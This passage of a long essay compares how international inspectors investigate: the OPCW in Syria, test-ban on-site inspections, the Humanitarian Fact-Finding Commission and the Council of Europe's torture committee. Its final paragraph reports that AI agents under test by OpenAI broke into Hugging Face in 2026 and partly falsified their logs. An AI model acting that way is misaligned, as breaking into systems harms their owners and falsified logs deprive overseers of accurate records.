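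The team's final report appeared on 1 March 2019, almost 11 months after the attack. It found "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon. Laboratories found no trace of a nerve agent.

### The leaked documents

Two OPCW inspectors disputed how the organisation had reached this conclusion. In May 2019 an assessment leaked in which the engineer Ian Henderson said he thought the two cylinders were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from aircraft. Brendan Whelan, a chemist on the Douma investigation, accused managers of suppressing findings that pointed away from a chlorine attack.

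The critics' best evidence concerns toxicology. The journalist Maté writes in *As US and OPCW move on, Brazil puts Syria cover-up on the record* that German military toxicologists consulted by the OPCW ruled out chlorine as the cause of the deaths, and that one speculated that someone had staged the scene. The OPCW later acknowledged in a legal filing, quoted in Transcend's *‘Highly Protected’*, that information from toxicologists "was not included in the Final Report".

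The filing came from a case that Whelan brought before the International Labour Organization's administrative tribunal after the OPCW had disciplined him for alleged breaches of confidentiality. According to Whelan (2026), the judges ordered the OPCW to reverse its decision and pay damages. Al-Bab (2026), a website on Middle Eastern politics, puts the award at €20,000 and points out that the case was about disciplinary procedure, not what happened in Douma.

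The OPCW's main response was an inquiry into the leaks, published in February 2020. It said that Henderson had not belonged to the fact-finding team and that Whelan had left in August 2018, before most of the analysis. Neither had seen all the evidence, and independent engineers had disagreed with Henderson about the cylinders. Fernando Arias, then the director-general, stood by the final report.

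A separate OPCW team re-examined the attack and concluded in January 2023 that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, killing 43 people. The team drew on 70 samples, 66 witness statements and models of how the cylinders fell and the gas spread. It found no concrete information to support the alternative explanations that Syria and other governments had suggested, including that the attack was staged.

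The critics have a fair complaint about the 2019 report. If experts consulted by the OPCW thought the deaths did not fit chlorine, the report should have included their opinion and the investigators' reasons for rejecting it. Leaving it out gave the critics a genuine document to cite for years. But the toxicologists had not examined the bodies either, and their doubts do not explain the chlorine compounds or the witness accounts. The evidence for an attack still seems considerably stronger than the evidence for a staged one.

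Brazil, whose diplomat José Bustani had been the OPCW's first director-general, raised the matter at the Executive Council in July 2026. Maté quotes its ambassador as saying that excluding the expert opinions "may have had an impact on the robustness of the conclusions". The passages Maté quotes do not claim that anyone staged the attack.

### Who was allowed to name the attacker

The inspectors in Ghouta could report what had happened, but RFE/RL reported that their mandate did not include attribution, a finding on who committed a violation. This limit made it easier for Syria to accept them, because it could still blame the rebels whatever they found. It also left attribution to governments. Britain, France and the United States said the evidence left no doubt that Assad was responsible. Turkey's Ministry of Foreign Affairs acknowledged the limited mandate but reached the same conclusion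 in its *Press Release Regarding the Report of the UN Investigation Mission* (2013). Russia called the inspectors' work "one-sided", according to The Moscow Times' *UN Says Chemical Arms Report on Syria Attack 'Indisputable'* (2013).

Outside analysts used the mission's measurements to try to work out where the rockets had been fired from, with mixed results. Human Rights Watch traced the rockets' paths back to an army base more than nine kilometres away. Later estimates gave the larger type of rocket a range of only two or three kilometres, too short for it to have come from the base.

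The OPCW's director-general created the Fact-Finding Mission in April 2014, with Syria's consent, after reports of chlorine attacks. The mission could decide whether someone had probably used a chemical as a weapon and which chemical it was, but not who had used it. It investigated the reported attacks in Khan Shaykhun and Douma.

In August 2015 the Security Council, including Russia, voted unanimously to create the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism. It took cases in which the Fact-Finding Mission had already found that chemical weapons were used or likely used, and tried to identify the people, groups or governments responsible. By late 2016 it had blamed Syrian government forces for three chlorine attacks and Islamic State for an attack with mustard agent.

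The Joint Investigative Mechanism's most important finding, in October 2017, was that the Syrian government was responsible for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun. Laboratories had found that impurities in the sarin matched those in an ingredient from the stockpile that Syria gave up in 2014. Russia objected that the investigators had not visited the town and had taken no samples at the airbase from which the aircraft allegedly flew. These were real gaps, but the chemical comparison did not depend on visiting either place.

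Russia vetoed an extension of the Joint Investigative Mechanism's mandate on 24 October, two days before the finding. It vetoed two more proposals on 16 and 17 November, and the mechanism closed.

Britain and its allies then turned to the OPCW, where no government has a veto. At a special session in June 2018, the members voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, and it set up the Investigation and Identification Team to do so. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), the team can investigate cases in which the OPCW has found use or likely use of chemical weapons, as well as cases on which the Joint Investigative Mechanism never reported. It names perpetrators when it has "reasonable grounds", but it cannot try or punish anyone.

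Russia argued that the vote had given the OPCW powers that belonged to the Security Council, and Syria under Assad refused to work with the team. By January 2026 the team had issued five reports naming perpetrators in seven cases: Syrian government forces in six and Islamic State in one, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. The latest report covered a chlorine attack by the Syrian air force at Kafr Zeita in 2016, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad.

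After the team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks at Ltamenah, in 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the sites involved in those attacks. Syria missed the deadline. In 2021 the members suspended its voting rights and barred it from holding office in the OPCW, as Al-Bab (2025) describes.

The majority vote let attribution continue after the vetoes, but it did not make governments agree on the findings. Russia had rejected the conclusions of the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which it had helped to create, and it had even less reason to accept those of a team it had voted against.

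### What inspectors found after Assad

The fall of Assad's government in December 2024 gave inspectors an unusual chance to compare their earlier conclusions with evidence from inside the country. The OPCW's director-general visited Damascus in February 2025 and spoke of a "reset" after 11 years of obstruction, according to UN Geneva (2025). In March, a team visited five locations, some of them undeclared, and said it had "unfettered access". The New Arab's *Chemical weapons inspectors granted access to Assad-era sites in Syria, say sources* reports that looting or bombing had damaged some of them.

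Syria had declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and 27 production facilities in 2013. The OPCW had verified the destruction of all the declared facilities and the chemicals removed from Syria, but its inspectors had never accepted the declaration as complete. They had raised 26 problems with it since 2014 and resolved only seven. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors Find New CW Agent in Syria* describes one example, in which they had found an unexpected warfare agent in large containers at a declared site.

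In May 2026, inspectors working with the new authorities found much stronger evidence at several undeclared sites: dozens of bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Syria's mission to the OPCW counted 54 aerial bombs and 25 ground-launched munitions, according to The Jerusalem Post. Deutsch of Reuters wrote that Syria's envoy also reported sarin ingredients and hexamine, a stabiliser that Assad's forces had used in sarin.

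The finds confirm that the inspectors were right to doubt Syria's declaration. They also support some of the attributions. According to Army Times, the bombs were of the type used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and the rockets were of the type used in Ghouta. According to cash.ch's *Zahlreiche Chemiewaffenbestände in Syrien entdeckt*, the sites were around Hama, Homs and Latakia, in areas that Assad's government held during the war. These finds make it harder to argue that only the rebels could have had such weapons.

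Caution is still warranted because the finds cannot prove who fired a particular rocket in 2013, and because the inspectors reached the sites with help from Assad's former enemies. Russia's delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame and said it had "long ago compromised itself", according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The munitions matched those used in sarin attacks, so they add little to the dispute over chlorine at Douma.

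Good access has not solved every problem either. Syria told the OPCW about a location near Aleppo with 75 undeclared cylinders, but the cylinders disappeared, and the army opened an investigation. Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites after Assad fell, and in March 2026 the war with Iran forced inspectors to leave Syria for several weeks. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, doubts that a fully accurate declaration will ever be possible (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). In May the OPCW still listed more than 100 suspected locations besides the 26 declared ones, and it had visited just over 20.

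In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 unfilled aerial bombs, the first verified destruction of chemical munitions in Syria since 2014. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that Syria had given the OPCW more than 100,000 pages of documents by late November. If records of orders, deliveries and flights have survived, they could be more useful than the munitions for identifying who was responsible for the attacks.

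Syria has arrested 18 people linked to the old chemical weapons programme and wants to put those responsible on trial. *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use* (Abdulghany, 2026) argues that prosecutors should charge a detainee with chemical weapons crimes only if they can identify a specific incident and evidence. The OPCW's findings will help identify the incidents, but evidence that an air force dropped a bomb does not by itself prove that a particular officer ordered it.

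## On-site inspection under the nuclear test ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions and requires inspectors to arrive within six days of a government's request. In Syria, by contrast, fighting and the authorities there largely determined how soon inspectors reached a site. Because the treaty sets a deadline and much of the evidence of an underground test disappears at known rates, it is possible to calculate how much would survive until inspectors arrived. But the treaty is not in force, and inspectors have used its procedures only in exercises.

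### From a signal to an inspection

The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide sensor network that will have 337 facilities when complete. They include 170 seismic stations, which record vibrations in the ground, and 80 stations that test the air for radioactive particles, 40 of which must also detect radioactive gases. Another 60 stations detect very low-frequency sound in the atmosphere, 11 detect sound in the oceans, and the other 16 facilities are laboratories. Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, told Kommersant in 2026 that the network was more than 90% ready. Floyd says in *Less testing was a choice* that it can detect an explosion equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT, about 3% of the Hiroshima bomb, and that it picked up every test North Korea declared.

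Only a member government can request an inspection. A detection does not start one automatically, although some people propose that arrangement for AI. The CTBTO shares its data with all members and filters out events that look like earthquakes or ordinary blasting, but governments have to judge what the remaining events were. A government's request must be based on data from the network, technical data from its own satellites and sensors, or both, so a defector's account would not be enough by itself.

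The treaty and its protocol, which CTBTO (2023) publishes as a booklet, set these deadlines:

| Latest time | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 hours after the request | The director-general passes the request to the accused government, which has 72 hours to answer questions about it |
| 96 hours after the request | The Executive Council votes |
| 6 days after the request | The team reaches the country, after giving at least 24 hours' notice |
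| 72 hours after arrival | Inspectors start work in the inspection area |
| 25 days after approval | The team sends the Council a progress report |
| 60 days after approval | The inspection ends, unless the Council extends it by up to 70 days |

The Council has 51 members, and at least 30 must vote in favour for the inspection to begin. The six days run from the request rather than the vote, so the organisation's staff must start preparing before they know the result. If the Council takes its full 96 hours, the team has only two days left to arrive.

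Inspectors may search a single area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, somewhat larger than Berlin, and no more than 50 kilometres across. The area has to be large because seismic stations locate an explosion only approximately. No more than 40 team members can be in the country at once, except during drilling, and none can be a national of the accusing or accused state. With the extension, the search can last up to 130 days.

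The host can declare restricted sites of up to four square kilometres each, with a combined area of up to 50 square kilometres, or 5% of a full-size inspection area. Inspectors can place instruments up to the boundary of such a site. If they show that they need to enter, the host must admit some of them, under managed access rules similar to those in the chemical weapons treaty. Most buildings stay closed for the first phase of the inspection, and the host always makes the final decision on access. Closing an area conceals less here than it would at a chemical plant, because inspectors outside it can record vibrations that travel through the ground.

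### What is left after six days

Two radioactive gases are especially useful to inspectors. A nuclear explosion produces xenon-133 by splitting atoms, and argon-37 when its neutrons hit calcium in the surrounding rock. Neither gas reacts readily with other substances, so both can seep to the surface through cracks. *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* (Mackby, 2015) gives half-lives of 5.24 days for xenon-133 and 35 days for argon-37.

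The fraction remaining after *t* days is ½ raised to the power of *t* divided by the half-life. Six days is about 1.15 half-lives of xenon-133, so 45% of it remains.

| Days since the explosion | Xenon-133 left | Argon-37 left |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 45% | 89% |
| 13 | 18% | 77% |
| 25 | 4% | 61% |
| 60 | 0.04% | 30% |

The first row optimistically assumes that a government requests an inspection on the day of the explosion. A seismic signal alone might come from an earthquake, so the government would probably wait to see whether radioactive gas reached a sensor. In the scenario for the 2014 exercise in Jordan, the request came a week after the explosion, a delay that the treaty's deadline does not limit. A team arriving six days after the request would have found 18% of the xenon-133 remaining.

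These percentages include all the remaining gas, wherever it is. Some of it may take weeks to reach the surface, and some may never get there. As Mackby notes, inspectors who find no radioactive material cannot conclude that there was no test.

Inspectors first set up instruments to record aftershocks. An underground explosion leaves a cavity, and the rock around it causes small tremors as it collapses. These tremors quickly become less frequent, and inspectors cannot recover data on any they miss. Soil sampling is less urgent because a sample taken a week late may still contain argon-37.

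Aftershocks also help inspectors decide where to look for gas. In Jordan the team analysed three to five gas samples a day. Even at five a day for 25 days, inspectors would have 125 samples, or one for every eight square kilometres of a full-size area. They could easily miss gas leaking from a few cracks unless they already knew roughly where the explosion had been.

In the first phase, which lasts up to 25 days after approval, inspectors can record aftershocks, look for signs of disturbance, measure radiation, and take samples of soil, water and gas. If the inspection continues, they can also search for cavities, pipes and cables using radar, artificial vibrations, and maps of small changes in gravity and magnetism. They may drill for radioactive samples only if a majority of the Council approves. The treaty requires inspectors to start with the least intrusive methods. This order also lets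 them collect short-lived evidence such as xenon, most of which will be gone in two months, before they search for lasting evidence such as buried pipes.

### Looking for a test in Jordan

The CTBTO held its first full-scale exercise in Kazakhstan in 2008 and its second beside the Dead Sea in November and December 2014. CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully* (2014) reports that the second took four years to prepare and involved 150 tonnes of equipment and over 200 experts. Labak, Chiappini and colleagues (2016) count more than 250 experts. Forty played the inspectors, and others played officials of Maridia, an imaginary country accused by its neighbour Alluvia.

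Alluvia made its request on 4 November, according to the CTBTO, and the first phase of the search began on 11 November, according to Mackby. Between those dates, the organisation moved people and equipment from Austria to Jordan and set up a base of inflatable tents and portable laboratories in a car park. The inspectors then installed 18 aftershock stations and searched the 1,000-square-kilometre area by helicopter and on the ground. They marked 29 places of interest and within ten days were concentrating on two of them, a locked door in a hillside and an old quarry.

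Maridia declared a restricted site at the quarry. From outside, inspectors could see cracked buildings and a pipe with wires coming out of it, and satellite photographs showed that the road had recently been improved. The inspectors used a machine to make holes up to about five metres deep and drew air from the ground overnight. The air contained xenon-133, a second xenon isotope and argon-37. Maridia blamed an earthquake and a factory that made medical isotopes. The factory could reasonably explain xenon in the wind, but it was a less convincing explanation for gas in the soil of a single quarry. The inspectors reported their measurements and left the verdict to governments, as the treaty requires.

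Rodents chewed through cables almost every day, and some data was lost as a result. Peter Sankey, a British scientist who had helped write the scenario, said the team needed to process information faster. When the cap fell off a pipe that an inspector was wiping for traces, Maridia's representative threatened to bar the team from the site.

Maridia also said that permission to bring in the heavy machines would normally take three weeks, although the actual delay was only a few days. In a real inspection, about 94% of the xenon-133 present at the start of a three-week delay would decay by the end of it. Inspectors have a right to use approved equipment, but Maridia could still delay them by raising questions about landowners, security and permits.

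The exercise showed that a team could move 150 tonnes of equipment and search a large area methodically, but it was a poor test of arriving in an unwilling country at six days' notice. The organisers had written a scenario with evidence to find, and they had known for years which country they were going to. Lassina Zerbo, who headed the CTBTO at the time, therefore overstated the result when he said it had shown that it was "absolutely hopeless" to try to hide a nuclear explosion.

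### Thirty years of rehearsal

Because inspections would be rare, the treaty relies on a roster of inspectors instead of full-time staff, and most inspectors get experience only from exercises. A permanent office trains them and keeps their equipment. The organisation has also run smaller exercises. Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise* mentions field tests of whether a host could eavesdrop on an inspection team's communications. In Hungary in 2024, 40 stand-in inspectors spent three weeks working with nearly 100 tonnes of equipment, according to Scoop's *High-level Visit Offers Behind The Scenes Look At CTBTO Build-Up Exercise* (2024).

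The CTBTO first planned the third full-scale exercise for Sri Lanka in 2025 but held it in Namibia in late 2026, 12 years after the one in Jordan. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reported that it involved about 250 experts and again about 150 tonnes of equipment. Floyd told Kommersant that the experts came from more than 60 countries, including Russia. Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026) reported that the teams had about 900 square kilometres to search for planted sites and that the exercise cost 150 million Namibian dollars.

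The treaty has been signed by 188 countries and ratified by 179, but it cannot take effect until 44 named countries have all ratified it. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine whose ratifications are still missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The sensor network is already operating, but no government can request an inspection until the treaty takes effect. North Korea has carried out six nuclear tests since the treaty opened for signature, and the CTBTO has inspected none of them.

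The missing procedure could be useful now. WTOP News' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) reports that in late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny, and said he had told the Defense Department to start testing "on an equal basis". If the explosions he alleged were well below 500 tonnes, the network might not have detected them, and the accusing country would have to persuade the Council with data from its own instruments.

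### Thirty votes to begin

Under the "green light" rule, an inspection can start only if at least 30 Council members vote for it, and the accuser and the accused cannot take part in the vote. If both have seats on the Council, 49 members can vote, and the accused government can block the inspection by persuading 20 of them to abstain or stay away. This threshold is lower than the 34 votes (a two-thirds majority) that the Council needs for most other important decisions, according to the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996).

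After the progress report, the treaty switches to a "red light" rule, under which the inspection continues unless a majority of all members, at least 26, votes within 72 hours to end it. If 27 members supported an inspection, ten opposed it and 12 abstained, the inspection could not start, but one already under way would continue. With the same votes, an inspection could start under the chemical weapons treaty, which requires three-quarters of the Council to vote against an inspection to block it.

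There are good reasons to require a positive vote before a test-ban inspection. An inspection can bring helicopters and dozens of foreigners into an area full of military bases for months. False alarms are likely because earthquakes also produce seismic signals and medical isotope plants also release xenon. Members can judge a request partly on data from a shared network, so they do not have to take the accuser's secret intelligence on trust.

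Still, 30 votes, or 59% of the Council, could be hard to get. When the IAEA's Board demanded in June 2026 that Iran account for its uranium, 21 of the Board's 35 members, or 60%, voted in favour. The comparison is rough, because the two bodies have different members and the IAEA vote was not about sending a team. But it suggests that a well-documented request could pass by only a vote or two, and a less certain one could easily fail.

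The vote causes little delay because preparations continue during it. The danger is a refusal, which stops all action on the request while the gases continue to decay. If the Council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, it can also charge the requesting state for the preparations and suspend that state's right to make another request. A government with good but incomplete evidence might therefore decide not to request an inspection.

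The treaty makes approval hardest to get at the start, when evidence is disappearing fastest and inspectors are using their least intrusive methods. Reversing this would preserve more evidence. Inspectors could begin recording aftershocks and sampling gas unless the Council stopped them, but would need a positive vote before entering buildings or using more intrusive equipment. Governments might well refuse, because many would regard the team's arrival as the most serious intrusion, and few Council members would want to be seen sending inspectors home early. But because half of an important piece of evidence is gone in just over five days, letting a limited first search begin unless members object seems the better choice.

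## Two small standing bodies: the Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission and the Committee for the Prevention of Torture

The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, which investigates violations of the laws of war, has been able to operate since 1991 but carried out its first mission only in 2017. The Council of Europe's Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT) made 22 country visits in 2025 alone. Both are small standing bodies of independent experts, and neither can enter a country whose government has never agreed to admit it. They differ in when governments consent and in who decides to start an investigation.

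### A commission that waits for a request

The Commission's powers come from Article 90 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extended the Geneva Conventions. In *The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes the Commission as a permanent body of 15 members. The states that have accepted its authority elect the members, who serve as individuals. The Commission has a secretariat in Berne but no full-time investigators, so it has to assemble a team for each mission.

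A state that joins Additional Protocol I accepts the Commission only if it makes a separate declaration. The Commission could be set up only after 20 states had made this declaration, which happened in 1991, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission*. By February 1997 the number had risen to 49. *Support for the International Humanitarian Fact Finding Commission (IHFFC)*, a later pledge from the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, puts it at 77, fewer than half of the protocol's members. The United States has never ratified the protocol.

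The Commission needs no further approval to act between states that have made the declaration. The ICRC adds that any of these states can request an enquiry into a conflict between two others. In all other cases, one side must make the request and the other must consent. Victims, charities, UN agencies and the Commission itself cannot start an enquiry.

For each enquiry, the Commission normally forms a chamber of seven. Five are its own members, none of them nationals of the warring parties, and each side may appoint one person from outside the Commission. The chamber reports to the parties in confidence, and the Commission can publish its conclusions only if all the parties ask it to. This secrecy is meant to let governments settle the facts without accusing each other in public.

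The Commission has tried to do more than the text requires. According to Kalshoven's *International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission*, it considers itself able to work in civil wars, although its founders had wars between states in mind, and to offer its services without an invitation. It offered them in October 2015, after an American aircraft attacked a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The charity wanted the Commission to investigate. Neither the United States nor Afghanistan had accepted the Commission's authority, and neither agreed to an enquiry, so the American armed forces investigated the attack themselves.

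### A mine on a track in Luhansk

The Commission undertook its first mission at the request of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), an intergovernmental security body that had unarmed monitors in eastern Ukraine. On 23 April 2017 an explosion struck one of the OSCE's armoured vehicles near Pryshyb, in the part of Luhansk region outside government control. It killed a paramedic and injured the two other people on board.

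Austria, which chaired the OSCE that year, suggested using the Commission. According to Austria's account in the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent's *Report*, the OSCE and the Commission then signed a memorandum of understanding and a "Distinct Arrangement" for this one investigation. The mission was therefore an offer of good offices, outside the enquiry procedure in Article 90, which the Commission had never used by 2017.

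The team inspected the site, the vehicle and material collected from the ground. It also interviewed witnesses, reviewed documents and had forensic doctors analyse the injuries. It presented its report on 7 September, 137 days after the explosion. The OSCE's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Independent Forensic Investigation* acknowledges that evidence may have disappeared or deteriorated in the long interval before the site inspection.

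The team still concluded that the explosive was most likely a Russian-made TM-62M anti-tank mine with a pressure fuze. Heavy vehicles used the track so often that a mine would probably not have survived there for months, and the team thought someone had laid this one only a day or two earlier. It considered the monitors an unlikely target because they rarely took that route and had planned the patrol late, which left little time to prepare an ambush. But because civilians regularly used the track, the team found that the recent laying of an anti-vehicle mine there was indiscriminate and broke the laws of war.

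The team could not say who had broken them because its mandate excluded criminal responsibility and accountability, according to the OSCE (2017). The make of the mine did not show who was responsible either, since both sides had Soviet-designed mines. The limit on the mandate probably made the mission easier to arrange in territory held by one of the warring sides, much as a similar limit had helped the UN team enter Ghouta.

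Russia withdrew its acceptance of the Commission in 2019. President Vladimir Putin told parliament that the risk of other states misusing the Commission for political purposes was growing. During the first five years of fighting in eastern Ukraine, both Russia and Ukraine recognised the Commission's authority, so either of them or any other accepting state could have requested an enquiry. Russia might have disputed whether Article 90 applied, because it denied being a party to that conflict. Since the withdrawal, the Commission has needed Russia's consent for any enquiry into the two countries' war, including the full-scale invasion of 2022.

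### Consent given once

The CPT's founding convention opened for signature in November 1987. A government consents to visits when it ratifies the convention, and the CPT does not have to ask again. All 46 members of the Council of Europe have ratified it. Many of the countries that joined the Council in the 1990s had to promise to ratify it as a condition of membership.

The convention lets the CPT visit any place where a public authority holds people against their will, including prisons, psychiatric hospitals and military detention facilities. Its delegations can move inside without restriction, interview detainees in private, speak to anyone who may have useful information, and read administrative and medical files. They must notify the government before a visit, but the convention sets no minimum period of notice, and they can go to places they have not named in advance. A government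 can object to a particular time or place only in exceptional circumstances, such as a threat to national defence or serious disorder in a prison. It must then immediately discuss with the CPT how the visit can go ahead.

The CPT visits every member periodically and can also make an ad hoc visit whenever it thinks the circumstances require one. It can do so without an accusation from a government or a vote by a council of governments.

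The Council of Europe's *35th General Report* (2026) covers the CPT's busiest year so far. In 2025 the CPT made eight periodic and 14 ad hoc visits, spending 208 days in 20 countries. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Council of Europe’s Committee for the prevention of torture (CPT)* records visits to 182 places of detention, including 74 prisons and 69 police stations. At the end of the year the CPT had 42 members, each elected in respect of a different country, and a secretariat of 28 people, some on temporary contracts. Outside experts and interpreters join the visits.

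The CPT's ordinary funding could not cover all 22 visits. Extra money that governments had provided after the Covid-19 pandemic and a voluntary contribution from Germany paid for four of them. The CPT inspected German prisons and police stations that year. Nothing suggests that the money influenced its findings, but an inspectorate that relies on donations from the states it inspects has a potential conflict of interest.

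### From police cells in Tbilisi to a published report

The Council of Europe's *Visit Report Georgia* (2026) describes a visit that shows how quickly the CPT can collect evidence and how long the public may wait to see it. It began on 18 November 2024 as a periodic visit by seven members, three secretariat staff, a forensic psychiatrist and four interpreters. They met ministers on the first day and then went to police stations, prisons and psychiatric hospitals.

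The delegation usually got in quickly, even where nobody expected it. The exception was on 22 November, when officers at Tserovani police station refused to let it speak to a handcuffed man in a police car. The delegation called the government's liaison officer for the visit, but could interview the man only later, after police had moved him to another building. Police can use even a delay of a few hours to threaten a witness. The report also describes a detainee who said that officers from the same station had beaten him that day to obtain information.

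On 28 November the prime minister announced that Georgia would not pursue talks on joining the European Union until 2028. Large protests began in Tbilisi, and police made many arrests. The delegation was due to present its first findings to the government the next day, but it postponed the meeting and spent the day in police buildings across the capital, interviewing people arrested at the protests.

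Most of them had visible injuries. Interviewed separately, they gave similar accounts of masked officers who beat people already under control and usually stopped after handing them over to unmasked police. These accounts were consistent with the injuries the delegation saw and with the notes of doctors at the detention centres, who had recorded large fresh bruises, broken teeth and a fractured skull.

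The preceding ten days of routine interviews strengthened the evidence. Until 28 November, the overwhelming majority of detainees had told the same delegation that police treated them correctly, so the CPT could distinguish the violence at the protests from normal police conduct in Georgia. A team arriving only after the protests would have found that comparison harder.

Two members and two staff returned on 21 and 22 January 2025 for what the annual report classifies as an ad hoc visit. They interviewed protesters who were still in prison and presented the delegation's findings to the government. The head of Georgia's Special Investigation Service, which investigated police abuse, told them it had been unable to identify any officers because they had worn no identification. The CPT also made an immediate request that the government confirm within three months that everyone held alone in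 certain prisons would have at least two hours of human contact a day. The government replied on 22 March.

The CPT adopted its full report at a meeting that ended on 4 July and sent it to the government a week later, asking for a response within six months. Inspectors had reached the injured protesters within about a day of the first protests, but the report did not become public until 18 February 2026, almost 15 months later. In June 2026 the CPT returned to Georgia to examine the treatment of people detained at the continuing protests.

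The response in Tbilisi in November 2024 was exceptionally fast because the delegation happened to be there already. In Türkiye, large protests began on 19 March 2025, while a CPT delegation was in the country visiting psychiatric hospitals. The CPT's visit to examine the treatment of people detained by police began on 7 April, the Council of Europe reported. A delay of 19 days is short for an international body, but many bruises fade in that time.

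### What secrecy buys

The CPT keeps its visit reports confidential unless the government agrees to publish them, and the government gets time to fix problems before anyone else learns of them. The CPT accepts these terms in exchange for access. It describes its role as helping governments prevent abuse rather than condemning them.

If a government refuses to cooperate or to improve conditions, the CPT can issue a public statement about the country. It must first let the government respond, and then two-thirds of its members must vote in favour. In its Georgia report, the CPT warned that continued inaction could lead it to consider a public statement. Such a statement carries no fine or other penalty. The CPT made four about Chechnya between 2001 and 2019, but Russia still kept most of the committee's reports secret.

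The CPT's dispute with Croatia tested the limits of confidentiality. In August 2020, the CPT made a five-day visit to investigate claims that Croatian police were beating migrants and forcing them back across the border. Its delegation visited Croatian border police stations and also went to Bosnia and Herzegovina, where it interviewed and medically examined migrants who said Croatian police had recently expelled them. This gave the CPT evidence that Croatian police could not control. Inside Croatia, the government gave the delegation incomplete information about places of detention and police obstructed its access to documents, according to the Council of Europe's *Croatia*.

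The CPT later published the report without Croatia's agreement. It was responding to statements that, according to the Council of Europe, it considered a misrepresentation of the report. The Croatian Ministry of the Interior's *Reaction to the unilateral publication of the CPT Report* complained that the CPT had ignored the ministry's arguments and relied on information nobody could verify. Confidentiality therefore gives a government some control over when damaging findings become public, but the government may lose that control if it misrepresents them.

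Critics object that secrecy protects the governments that least deserve protection. In *CPT once again did not visit İmralı* (2025), the Kurdish news agency Mezopotamya Ajansı criticises the CPT's silence about the island prison where Türkiye holds Abdullah Öcalan, founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party. The CPT last visited the prison in 2022, and its report was still unpublished when the agency wrote in April 2025.

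The figures in the CPT's annual report support part of this criticism. By the end of 2025 the CPT had sent 519 reports to current members of the Council of Europe, and 496 of those reports, or 96%, were public. Some of the other 23 were too recent for governments to have had much time to publish them, but seven concerned Türkiye. Russia, which left the Council in 2022, had allowed publication of only four of the 27 reports about it, and so accounted for half of all the CPT's unpublished reports.

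The usual reply is that these governments would not have admitted inspectors on any other terms. Even a secret report informs officials of specific abuses they can stop, and inspectors can return to see whether they did. The CPT heard in 2025 that staff at Tiszalök prison in Hungary had continued to beat prisoners after its 2023 visit, but that the situation had improved substantially since the management changed in late 2024. In 2024, it found that Romania's forensic psychiatric hospitals still had many of the serious problems it had reported two years earlier.

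Confidentiality seems worth accepting in most of Europe, where it usually delays publication without preventing it. Eighteen countries had agreed by the end of 2025 to publish all future reports automatically, and Britain and Latvia joined them early in 2026. The value of confidentiality in Russia is much harder to assess. The CPT made 30 visits there that might not have happened without it, but most of the reports are secret, so outsiders cannot judge what those visits achieved.

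### Why their records differ

Advance consent is the clearest legal difference between the two bodies, but it alone cannot explain the Commission's idleness. Dozens of states have accepted the Commission in advance, yet none had obtained an Article 90 enquiry by 2017. Members of the chemical weapons treaty have also consented in advance to challenge inspections, and nobody has requested one.

Who can start an investigation probably matters more. An Article 90 enquiry requires one government to accuse another, which carries the same risks of retaliation and embarrassment that discourage challenge inspections. The CPT chooses where to go, so nobody had to accuse Georgia or Croatia before it visited. It can do this only because member states consented in advance. If it had needed permission for each visit, governments could have refused the awkward ones.

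The CPT can act quickly partly because it makes routine visits, so its staff and members work together throughout the year and governments are used to receiving them. A visit is also less of an accusation when every member state gets one. The Commission, by contrast, had to negotiate two agreements and assemble a team before it could investigate one explosion. But routine work does not guarantee access to the most important places, as the IAEA found in Iran.

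The lower military stakes also help the CPT, since a government can open a prison to inspectors without revealing how it would fight a war. The Luhansk mission suggests that high stakes do not always prevent an investigation, at least when the question is narrow and investigators are not allowed to name the culprit. Two bodies are too few to determine how much each of these differences contributed.

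Russia provides a partial test, because the CPT had the same treaty rights there before and after the invasion of Ukraine. The CPT last visited in 2021, although Russia remained legally bound by the convention after leaving the Council of Europe. In October 2025 Russia gave notice that it was withdrawing from the convention, and its obligation to admit inspectors ended on 1 November 2026. According to Alan Mitchell, the CPT's president, no independent outside body now monitors places of detention in Russia.

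## Outside investigation of the AI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a command line, that let it carry out long tasks with little supervision. No treaty gave anyone the right to investigate, but OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine its records and question its staff. Their investigation involved valuable trade secrets and logs that the agents had partly falsified, and an international AI inspector would face many of the same difficulties.

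### From the first warnings to the reports

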